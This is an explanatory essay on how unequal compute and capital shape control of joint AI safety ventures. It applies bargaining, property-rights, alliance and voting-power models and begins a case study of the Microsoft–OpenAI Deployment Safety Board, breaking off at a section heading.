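# Who controls joint AI safety projects when the partners have unequal compute and capital

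## What a joint AI safety venture is and what it means to control one

A joint AI safety venture is a project in which two or more companies or governments pool money, computing power, AI models or staff to make AI safer, with some agreed way of making decisions together. Most of the companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and a few others. Governments usually take part through public institutes whose technical staff test those models.

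The partners rarely have equal resources. One may own both the model under study and the computers that run it, while the other brings a small team of specialists and a modest grant. Even if they have equal formal votes, the poorer partner may have no say over what happens. This is an old problem in business and diplomacy, and it has come up again in AI because a handful of American companies hold most of what safety work needs.

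Joint safety ventures take several forms:

- A shared review board examines a model before its developer releases it. Microsoft and OpenAI set one up and called it the Deployment Safety Board.
- In mutual testing, two developers probe each other's models for dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot.
- A standards body writes common technical rules for testing, so that outsiders can compare one developer's results with another's.
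- A pooled research fund pays for work by outside researchers. The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute leads, started with more than £15 million and had the support of Canadian public bodies, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic and several philanthropies, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from the British science ministry.
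- A network of public institutes lets governments share methods and run tests together. The main one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of American competition law, adds two ways companies could go further. They could share access to compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train, run and test AI models) and agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Two companies could also deal directly with each other instead of working through an intermediary, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum. Felstead thinks direct dealings can produce deeper cooperation and binding commitments.

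A voluntary agreement to let a public institute test a model counts as a joint safety venture, because the developer supplies the model, the institute supplies the testers, and both have to accept the terms. A developer that is only complying with the law has not joined a venture. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report on them.

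### What safety work needs, and who has it

To find a dangerous ability before the public can use it, a tester needs the model before release, when only the developer has it. Such pre-deployment testing is a large part of the British AI Security Institute's work. The developer may offer testers the finished product over the internet, a version with its safety filters off, or a look at the model's internal workings. Fuller access allows tests that more limited access rules out.

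A large supply of compute matters because a serious test may involve many thousands of long runs, or retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive. This work occupies chips that a developer could use to serve customers or train its next model. Felstead argues for pooling compute partly because it would help smaller laboratories and partly because safety work would no longer go short of compute whenever chips are scarce.

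Specialist staff are so scarce that money alone does not secure them. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. The shortage has also pushed up pay. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million, which no public institute could offer.

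Legal authority is the one resource that companies do not have. A government can compel a developer to disclose test results, forbid a release, or reassure rivals that cooperating on safety will not bring a competition lawsuit. In practice, most governments have made little use of this authority. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty middle powers, which are countries (and, in this sample, the EU) with real economic or regulatory weight but no developer of frontier models. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. The working paper leaves out the United States and China, where the frontier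 developers are, so it describes the governments that already had the least power over those developers. Such governments can bring expertise and goodwill to a joint venture, but they have very little power to compel developers.

### The powers that make up control

Control of a joint venture is best understood as a set of specific powers, or control rights, which different partners can hold.

Anyone can propose a joint venture, but it can't start without the partner who owns the scarcest input. For example, an institute can invite a company to submit a model for testing, but the company can decline. Rival companies face a further obstacle because an agreement between them to hold back a product may look like a cartel to a competition authority. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what coordination the law permits, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of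 a lawsuit may stop companies from cooperating.

Setting the agenda means choosing which models to examine, for which risks and by what date. This power is easy to underrate because whoever holds it can keep an awkward subject off the agenda without overruling anyone.

Whoever possesses the model can grant or withdraw access to it. A contract may promise a tester six weeks with a system, but the developer's engineers issue the passwords. They can cut the tester off in minutes, and any remedy the tester has takes far longer.

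Blocking a release is the strongest of these powers because it lets one partner interfere with the other's main business. Its value depends heavily on timing. A veto a month before launch delays the product, but a veto after launch means withdrawing a product that customers already use, which few boards will do on ambiguous evidence.

A partner that cannot block a release may still be able to publish its findings. This gives it some influence even without a vote, because bad results can embarrass a developer, worry its customers or attract regulators. Developers have legitimate reasons to review a draft first (for example, a report on how a model helped with a cyberattack could help other attackers), but they can also use the review to soften or delay a finding.

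Partners can also leave, and identical exit clauses may have very different consequences for each of them. Those consequences depend on a party's fallback, which is what it gets if the partners reach no agreement or if it walks out. A company that quits a testing programme keeps its model, customers and staff, though it may get some bad press. The institute it was working with loses access to what it exists to study. Because both sides know this from the start, their fallbacks affect how they use every other power, even in ventures that nobody ever leaves. Bargaining theory describes this effect precisely.

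### Formal and real control

Formal control is the right to decide, as written in a contract, charter or treaty. Real control is the ability to determine what happens, with or without that right.

Suppose a company and a public institute agree to review each new model together. They have equal votes, and either can hold up a release for thirty days. The company hands over its next model five days before the planned launch. It runs the model on its own servers, limits how many queries the institute's testers can send each day, and can end the agreement at a month's notice. The night before the launch, the testers have finished a fifth of their planned tests and have one worrying result they have not reproduced. The institute could delay the launch, but it cannot yet justify doing so, and it suspects the company would give notice if it used its veto on a hunch. The launch goes ahead because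 of limits the company set, even though nobody has broken the agreement and the institute still has its formal control.

The partner with less money sometimes has real control. If the company's largest customers would not buy a model without the institute's approval, or if a minister were about to decide on a new law, the company might well wait for the full test results even though no contract required it to. Finding out who has real control requires looking at what each partner could do to the other and what happened when they wanted different things.

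### How unequal the partners are

Abecassis and colleagues, several of whom work at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. For October 2025 they count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. (The H100 is an Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit of computing power.)

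The shares are more useful than the counts. They come originally from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, and describe large clusters of chips as of May 2025. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than the count for the entire United States two months earlier. The count must therefore miss most of the world's chips, and the 75–15–5 split is right only to the extent that the missing chips are distributed similarly.

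According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of global AI compute, and Google alone owns roughly a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. Ownership probably matters more than location for control. A government can tax or inspect a data centre on its territory, but the owner ordinarily decides who uses the chips.

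The table below compares three developers with Britain's AI Security Institute, which Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* describes as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. The compute figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90 percent intervals. The money column mixes different measures because no single one is available for all four. It draws on Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) for OpenAI, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) for Anthropic.

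| Party | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | About $50 billion to spend on compute in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Alphabet: about $200 billion of capital spending in 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | $107.3 billion raised from investors in November 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | – | About £66 million a year |

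Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, or about $50 million a day, so the institute's yearly budget would have covered about two days of that spending. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but this does not change the order of magnitude of the gap. The institute's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, according to Mint.

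Companies can also contribute in kind. Britain's autumn 2026 budget included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Model credits are prepaid use of a company's AI models. At face value, the two companies may be contributing more than the state. But the companies set the prices that determine that value, and a public body can't spend the credits on salaries or another company's chips.

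The developers still depend on other companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, and part of another, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Google was also among the companies in line to buy Anthropic shares privately alongside the November flotation. A developer much larger than any public institute can therefore still be the weaker partner when it negotiates with a supplier.

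### How to tell whether a partner has lost control

A testing agreement from the 2020s and a satellite consortium from the 1960s have little in common on the surface. Five questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Who proposed the venture? The proposer usually wants something it cannot get alone.
2. Who supplied what? This shows which partner depended on the other, and for which input.
3. Who could say no on paper? The answer is the formal control.
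4. What happened when the partners disagreed? Real control is hard to see while everyone wants the same thing.
5. What would leaving have cost each of them? This is the fallback, or as near to it as the record allows.

A partner has lost control if it held a right that the others ignored when it mattered, or if it gave up that right in a later renegotiation. Never having had a veto does not count as losing control, though it may mean the partner made a poor bargain. A partner that trades its veto for money or better access has lost control by this definition, even if it was glad to make the trade, so what it received in return also matters.

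Cases are harder to judge when nobody ever used the right. The partners may have agreed about everything, or the weaker one may have kept quiet about its objections because it expected to lose more by raising them. These cases look the same from outside, and the test counts neither as a loss of control, so it will tend to understate how often weaker partners give way. The test also applies to stronger partners: a rich company or a large state has lost control if it finds it cannot enforce a right against a poorer ally.

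## What bargaining models predict when partners are unequal

Economists and political scientists have studied bargaining between unequal partners since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly among firms, trade unions and states. Five of their models apply to joint AI safety projects, covering how each partner's alternatives to a deal affect its terms, who decides matters that the contract leaves open, whether a promise to share control later is believable, who pays for something that benefits everyone, and how much influence a vote carries. The models rest on different assumptions and sometimes lead to opposite predictions.

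### Splitting the gains from cooperation

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two parties should expect to gain from a chance to work together. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. He required that no other deal be better for both of them, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that ruling out deals they would not have chosen anyway leave their choice unchanged. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions: the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, where a gain is whatever a party gets beyond its fallback.

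If the parties can pay each other, each ends up with its fallback plus half of what cooperation adds. Suppose a developer and a public institute can run a testing project worth £100m to them together. Without an agreement, the developer would get £60m and the institute £10m. Cooperation therefore adds £30m, and each side takes £15m, so the developer gets £75m and the institute £25m. If the institute raises its fallback to £30m, perhaps by finding another developer to work with, cooperation adds only £10m, and the developer gets £65m and the institute £35m.

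The institute would have done equally well by lowering the developer's fallback from 60 to 40, because the split depends only on the difference between the two fallbacks. A government can therefore get its institute better terms either by paying for alternatives, such as the institute's own chips, or by making refusal more expensive for developers, for example by barring those that refuse from public contracts.

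This model describes how partners divide value, and its implications for control are less obvious. Partners who can pay each other will choose whichever arrangement is worth most to them jointly and settle the split with money, so inequality affects who pays whom but not who decides. Suppose a veto over releases is worth 20 to the institute and would leave the developer 10 worse off. The institute gets the veto however poor its fallback is, though it pays more if its fallback is poor. If the veto would leave the developer 35 worse off, the institute doesn't get it even with an excellent fallback.

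That result depends on the partners being able to pay each other. In Nash's own example of barter, Bill and Jack have no money, so they swap possessions. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a ball that Bill values at 2 and Jack values at only 1. This lowers the total value they get from the swap, but Bill has no better way to compensate Jack for things Bill wants badly. Public institutes are often in Bill's position. An institute that can't pay a developer for earlier access may accept a longer confidentiality period instead, even if it values the freedom to publish more than the developer values its silence.

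Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other without its consent. An AI developer can, since a dangerous model may harm the public whether or not the institute agreed to its release. In a 1953 extension, Nash let each side first commit to what it would do if the talks failed, so that these threats determined the fallbacks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) warn in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that this version makes sense only if the threats are binding. A developer could hardly bind itself to release an untested model out of spite, but it can credibly say that it will launch on schedule, because it wants to do that anyway.

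Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different conditions and derived a rule that divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have gained. With fallbacks of 60 and 10, this also gives 75/25. But suppose the law stops the institute from taking more than 25. Nash's rule still gives 75/25, since the law forbids only deals the partners would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives 80/20, because the institute's largest possible gain is now half the developer's. A limit on what a public body may accept could therefore reduce its share even if it would not have exceeded that limit.

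### When a partner can only walk out

Nash left out the negotiation itself. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models it as two parties taking turns to propose how to divide a prize. The party that hears a proposal can accept it or make its own in the next round, but the prize is worth less to both of them the longer they wait. The first offer succeeds, as the survey by Binmore and colleagues explains, because a sensible proposer offers the other party exactly what it could get by refusing and waiting. If the prize loses 10 percent of its value to both parties each round, the proposer keeps about 53 out of 100 and offers 47, which is what getting 53 a round later would be worth to the other party now. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50/50.

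A party that loses more from delay gets less. If a week's delay costs the developer 3 percent of the project's value and the institute 1 percent, the institute gets 75 percent of the value when little time passes between offers. Wealth affects the split only through patience, and it could make a party more or less patient. A company with billions in the bank can wait, but one that is racing a competitor to launch may lose more in a week than a public body loses in a year.

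In the next case, either party can quit and take its fallback. Without fallbacks, two equally patient partners would split the 100 evenly. The developer can get 60 by quitting, so the institute has to match that, and the result is 60/40. The institute's fallback of 10 has no effect, because the developer knows the institute wouldn't give up 40 to get 10. Raising that fallback to 30 wouldn't change the split either, because 30 is still less than 40.

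| Fallbacks (developer/institute) | Nash's rule | Fallback available only by quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 60/10 | 75/25 | 60/40 |
| 60/30 | 65/35 | 60/40 |
| 40/10 | 65/35 | 50/50 |

A government that spends money to improve its institute's alternatives needs to know which bargaining model applies. Under Nash's rule, the institute gains half of every improvement. If the institute can use the alternative only by quitting the negotiation, it gains nothing until the alternative is better than the deal it would otherwise have reached.

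The terms partners agree on depend largely on what happens to each of them during a disagreement. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk that talks break down. Both lead to Nash's rule if the fallbacks are measured correctly. If the main danger is that an outside event, such as an election, ends the talks, each side's fallback is what it would have after the breakdown. If delay is the main cost, the fallback is what each side receives while the dispute lasts. In wage bargaining, for example, that is each side's income during a strike. A developer that keeps selling its current model while an institute waits for access to the next one has a strong fallback of this second kind, so it doesn't need to threaten to quit.

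Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two treatments on people in *An outside option experiment*. The prediction that a fallback matters only if a bargainer would take it performed well against the common practice of putting every fallback into Nash's rule. This result favours the last column of the table for negotiations in which the only alternative is to leave, but a dispute over access to a model is much messier than an experiment with a clear procedure.

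Small differences in procedure can also change the result. If a party can leave immediately after the other has refused its offer, it can present the offer as final. The model then has several equilibria (stable outcomes in which neither party would do better by acting differently), and the other party believes the threat to leave in some of them and ignores it in others. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets the parties choose how to treat each other while they disagree, and it also finds several possible outcomes. Testing agreements have this feature, since a developer can cut the testers' daily queries during a dispute and an institute can brief ministers. When three reasonably patient parties must all agree, any division can be an equilibrium, so these models predict little about a network of ten institutes.

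### Control over what the contract leaves out

All these models assume the parties can write down everything they agree on. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, instead assume that a contract will leave some things out. Their simplest example is a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and later wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this residual control, the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract hasn't explicitly given away.

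In their model, each partner first makes investments that are valuable mainly within the relationship. Later, they bargain over what to do next. Since both have the same information about what has happened and renegotiation costs nothing, they always reach the decision that is best for the two of them, whoever owns the press. But the owner gets more of the benefit because it can refuse. Each partner foresees this, so giving ownership to one leads it to invest more and the other to invest less. The partners do best when the one whose investment matters more is the owner.

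Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that a tycoon, the only customer, values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give him 80, less than his training costs, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can hire another skipper, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which covers his training.

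The chef's difficulty is known as hold-up: a partner presses for better terms after the other has made an investment it can't recover elsewhere. A developer that lends compute and can withdraw it can do this. Suppose an institute could spend 60 on testing tools that work only with one developer's model, on that developer's servers. The project would be worth 100 with the tools and nothing without them. Because the institute can't recover the 60 once it is spent, the two sides would bargain over the full 100 and take 50 each, and the institute would lose 10. It foresees this and doesn't build the tools, so the partners miss out on a project that would have left them 40 better off together.

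A contract that guaranteed the institute 70 would solve the problem if it could also specify what the developer has to supply. But "access" can mean the newest model or last year's, with thousands of chips or whatever chips are free at night. The developer can keep its promise and still deliver too little for the tools to work. The institute will hold back as long as it thinks the developer might do this, even if the developer doesn't intend to.

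Partial ownership may not help much. Hart and Moore also imagine that the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, which are useless without each other. Each can then withhold his part to demand better terms, so the tycoon has to reach a deal with both. If the chef owned both parts, his incentive to invest would rise, the skipper's would stay the same, and the tycoon would have one fewer person to pay. Chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are complementary in the same way. An institute that buys its own chips still needs the developer's permission to run the model on them. Developers that rent their data centres are similarly exposed to the companies that own the buildings.

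*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) applied this approach to research and asked who should own the results. Suppose a developer funds a small research partner. If the research partner has control, it works hard because it will share in whatever it discovers. The project yields 120, and each side gets 60. If the funder has control, the research partner makes little effort because it will get nothing. The project then yields 90, all of which goes to the funder.

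The partners are 30 better off in total when the research partner has control, but the funder is 30 worse off. The funder would give up control for a payment of at least 30, and the research partner would be willing to pay up to 60 but has no cash. It could promise the funder a larger share of the results instead, but that would reduce its own reward for working hard. So the funder keeps control, and the partners miss out on the extra 30. This can't happen the other way round, because if the project were worth more under the funder's control, the funder could buy control.

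The model therefore predicts that small research organisations will lack control most often when they are short of money, even where their control would produce better research. Economists have since tested this prediction on biotechnology contracts. The model also implies that a third party, such as a philanthropy, could improve the outcome by providing the missing 30. The money would have to be available when the partners allocate control, because a later grant for running the project, even a larger one, doesn't buy control back.

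### Promises to share control later

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both could do better by settling. Suppose one state has a 60 percent chance of winning a territory worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. Any settlement that gives that state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. One of Fearon's explanations was that the states may be unable to make promises they would later want to keep. Robert Powell developed this explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and showed that the danger of war is greatest when shifts in power are large and rapid.

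Suppose an institute has a testing method that a developer needs now but will be able to copy within a year. They bargain over influence on the developer's releases, worth 100 this year and 100 next year. The institute could instead take the method to a rival company, which would give the institute influence worth 130 over the two years and leave the first developer with 40. Once the developer has copied the method, its fallback will be worth 60 and the institute's 10, so under Nash's rule the institute can expect only 25 of next year's 100.

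Even if the developer gives up all of this year's influence, the institute can count on no more than 125, so it goes to the rival. The two original partners then get 170 between them instead of 200. A promise of 50 next year would have saved the deal, but the institute has no reason to believe it because the developer will no longer need the institute by then.

A rich developer can sometimes solve the problem by paying the institute in advance for everything it will lose, which most states in Powell's setting can't do. But a public institute usually wants a say over next year's models, and the developer can't hand over those decisions today. The developer can make its promise of a say more believable by giving the institute something that stays valuable after power has shifted, such as a veto that courts will enforce. The institute can protect itself by handing over its method in stages,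 though Britain found this hard when it shared its early atomic research with the United States.

These models all concern a partner whose contribution is wanted now but may not be wanted later. They are less worrying for a partner whose contribution remains scarce. For example, a government that must approve every new data centre will have leverage as long as developers keep building them.

### Who pays for a shared good

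When a developer publishes a safety finding, competitors and governments can all use it, even if they did not help pay for it. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser analysed goods of this kind in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), with NATO as their main example. A member that deters an attack on the alliance also protects the members that spent very little.

Suppose each round of published tests costs 30. A large partner values the first round at 60 and the next four at 51, 42, 33 and 24. A small partner values each round a third as much, at 20, 17, 14, 11 and 8. The large partner pays for only four rounds, because a fifth is worth 24 to it. The small partner pays for none, because even the first is worth only 20 to it. So the large partner gets three quarters of the benefit and pays the whole cost. The partners also do too little testing, because a fifth round would have cost 30 and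 been worth 32 to them together.

Olson and Zeckhauser found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. This isn't clean evidence of free riding, because members also arm for their own purposes.

The model is about costs, but it also implies that the large partner controls which tests are run. A small partner that contributes nothing can't threaten to withhold its contribution, so it has to accept the tests the large partner buys. But the large partner can't easily threaten to withdraw its money, because it would suffer most if the testing stopped.

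The "large" partner here is the one that values the good most, which in AI safety may not be the richest. A government answers for harm to its whole population, while a developer may care mainly about its own liability and reputation. The government could then pay most of the cost of testing a far richer company's models.

### Votes and voting power

Ventures with several members often decide by vote, giving more votes to members that contribute more. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, argued in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965) that a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. He proposed measuring voting power by how often a member's vote changes the outcome.

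Suppose members A, B and C have 52, 24 and 24 percent of the votes. Under simple majority rule, A can pass or defeat anything alone. B and C together have 48 percent of the votes, but they can never change a result, so voting power is 100/0/0. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, three combinations of members can pass it:

| Members in favour | Share of votes | Members whose withdrawal would defeat the proposal |
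|---|---|---|
| A and B | 76% | A and B |
| A and C | 76% | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100% | A only |

A casts three of the five decisive votes, and B and C cast one each, so A has 60 percent of the voting power and B and C have 20 percent each. A can block any proposal alone, whereas B and C have to vote together to block one. If the threshold were 80 percent, every proposal would need all three members, and each would have a third of the voting power.

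A small partner might therefore gain more from a better voting rule than from extra votes. Its power also depends on how the votes are split. If three partners hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority, any two can outvote the third, so the partner with 2 percent has as much voting power as the others.

Banzhaf's calculation treats all combinations of members as equally likely, but in real alliances some are more likely than others. An alternative index by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik is based on members joining a coalition one at a time in random order. It measures how often each member's arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. Under the two-thirds rule, it gives roughly 67/17/17. Both indices leave out agenda-setting and anything members can do to each other outside the meeting. If A owns the computers, B and C may hesitate to outvote it even where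 the rules let them. The satellite consortium Intelsat used weighted votes for years, so its members had to deal with this difference between formal voting power and actual influence.

### When partners don't know each other's position

Partners rarely know each other's fallbacks. Suppose a project is worth 100, and an institute with a fallback of 10 can make one final offer to a developer. The institute doesn't know whether the developer's fallback is 40 or 80. If it offers 80, the developer accepts in either case and the institute keeps 20. If it offers 40, a developer with a fallback of 40 accepts and the institute keeps 60, but a developer with a fallback of 80 refuses and the institute gets only 10.

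The lower offer is better for the institute if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the developer's fallback is 40. At even odds, the institute can expect 35 from the lower offer, compared with 20 from the higher one. So it makes the lower offer, and half the time the talks fail, even though a deal would have left the two partners a combined 10 better off. The developer can't prevent this by saying its fallback is 80, because it would say the same if its fallback were 40.

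Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied alternating offers between parties of uncertain patience. In models of this kind, a party can show that it has little to gain from a deal by holding out when delay is expensive. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, shows that a good fallback can interfere with this signal. If a seller can break off talks and sell elsewhere, a buyer who places a low value on the good has less chance to prove it by waiting. Buyers who place a high value on it then can't always accept at once, and the seller ends up worse off than it would with no alternative.

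Private information undermines Grossman and Hart's conclusion that partners always reach the best joint decision after the event, because a developer that hides a bad test result can mislead the institute about which decision is best. In Olson and Zeckhauser's setting, it gives each partner a reason to understate how much it values the shared good, in the hope that others will pay. It rarely affects Banzhaf's calculation, which needs only the rules and the votes, because members usually know both.

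Recent research has studied these problems in negotiations between AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the reasons AI agents may fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose a partial remedy. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. One owner values the first time slot at 3 and the second at 1, while the other values the first at 1 and the second at 3. Both value a third slot at 1, and neither gets anything if they don't meet. If each assistant expects the other to give way, each insists on its owner's favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen.

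DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the assistants are programs that can read each other's code. Each program can include a routine that checks whether the default strategies would clash. If they would, and both routines propose the same better outcome, the programs switch to it. Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, neither loses by adding such a routine. Each also does best to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff that side could get from any efficient deal, which is 1 in this example.

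Developers and governments can't read each other's intentions the way they could read code, so the result doesn't apply directly to them. But DiGiovanni and colleagues note that countries could do something similar by passing laws that bind them only if other countries' laws meet stated conditions. Two governments could require testing this way without either having to go first, and companies could write similar conditions into their contracts.

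### Where the models disagree

The models disagree most about whether money determines control. If both partners can pay, Nash's model implies that a veto goes to whichever partner values it more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a poor partner may not get control even when control would be worth more in its hands. A public institute that can't bid against a developer for a veto is closer to that poor partner, unless its government is willing to pay.

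The stronger partner takes most of the value in Nash's model but pays most of the cost in Olson and Zeckhauser's, because it can exclude the weaker partner only in the first. A developer can deny an institute access to an unreleased AI model, so bargaining over access should favour the developer. Anyone can use a finding once it is published, so the developer may pay for research that benefits partners with no leverage over it.

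The voting and bargaining models also predict different outcomes when partners' votes are more equal than their fallback options. Banzhaf's count gives a small member real power under a two-thirds rule. In a bargaining model, a large member that keeps losing votes can threaten to leave, and if the venture is worthless without it, the others may give way before a vote.

| Model | What would count against it |
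|---|---|
| Nash's rule | A partner's fallback improves, and its terms do not. |
| Alternating offers with a right to quit | Terms change because of an improved fallback that is still too poor for anyone to take. |
| Incomplete contracts | Partners invest heavily in work that they can use only with someone else's asset, although the owner is free to exclude them. |
| Aghion and Tirole on cash | Research partners short of money hold control as often as equally capable ones with plenty. |
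| Shifting power | A partner that has become much stronger keeps sharing control when it could stop at little cost. |
| Shared goods | The partner that benefits most pays no more than its share of the benefit, although it can't exclude the others. |
| Voting power | Decisions regularly follow the wishes of members whose votes can't change the result. |

Reputation complicates several of these tests. A developer that could safely cut off one institute may hold back because it wants to work with others, and a state may keep a promise against its immediate interest to help secure the next treaty. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that they treat the relationship as a single event and that repeated dealings can help enforce unwritten agreements. A kept promise is therefore the strongest evidence against the hold-up and shifting-power models when nobody else was watching or when the stronger partner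 had little future business to protect.

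## Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created the Deployment Safety Board to review powerful AI models before either company released them. OpenAI built the models, while Microsoft supplied most of the money and nearly all of the computers. Both companies sold products based on the models, so both stood to lose if the board held back a model. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the model had safety approval.

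### What each company supplied

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. By 2019 it needed more compute than donations could buy, so it set up a profit-making subsidiary under the non-profit's control and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI spent much of the money on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In 2020, Microsoft also obtained an exclusive licence to the code of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time.

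Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and Azure remained OpenAI's only cloud. OpenAI's non-profit board still governed the company, and Microsoft had no vote on it. Citing documents its reporters had seen, Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand control to Microsoft until it had repaid more than the investment. That description fits the division of profits better than the legal position.

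The contracts also restricted Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran its AI division, said in late 2025 that until recently they had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's directors alone would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. On paper, OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its most valuable future models by declaring that it had built AGI.

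Each company could therefore use the other's dependence to demand better terms. OpenAI had nowhere else to train its models, and Microsoft was building data centres and products around models it might one day lose access to. But OpenAI was much more dependent in 2022 and 2023, because it needed chips every day, while the AGI clause would matter only at some unknown date.

### How the board was supposed to work

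Microsoft (2023) gives the fullest public description of the board, in a statement prepared for Britain's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them to. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a Microsoft product. Staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, drawing on adversarial tests and sometimes on outside evaluators. The board's job included finding out what the model could do.

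Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint board's review. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add further safeguards. It therefore had a second chance to stop a product, even if the joint board had approved it. Microsoft did not describe any equivalent right for OpenAI over Microsoft's products.

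The statement presents the board as a joint creation and does not say which company proposed it. It also omits who the members were, how many each company appointed, what the thresholds were and how the board voted. Without these details, it is impossible to calculate each company's voting power. For example, if each company appointed half the members, a simple majority rule would let either one block a release, unless a chair from one company had the casting vote.

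Some evidence suggests that the board's approval was meant to be binding. In July 2024, OpenAI told a group of senators that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) quoted this in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked what the threshold was, how the board decided, and who could veto a release or overrule a veto. They still didn't have this information three years after the companies had set up the process.

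According to a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If this is right, the joint board considered changes to a model separately and didn't approve them automatically. The account also suggests that OpenAI's directors, who had ultimate authority over the company, relied on Altman to tell them what the joint board had decided.

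### The test in India

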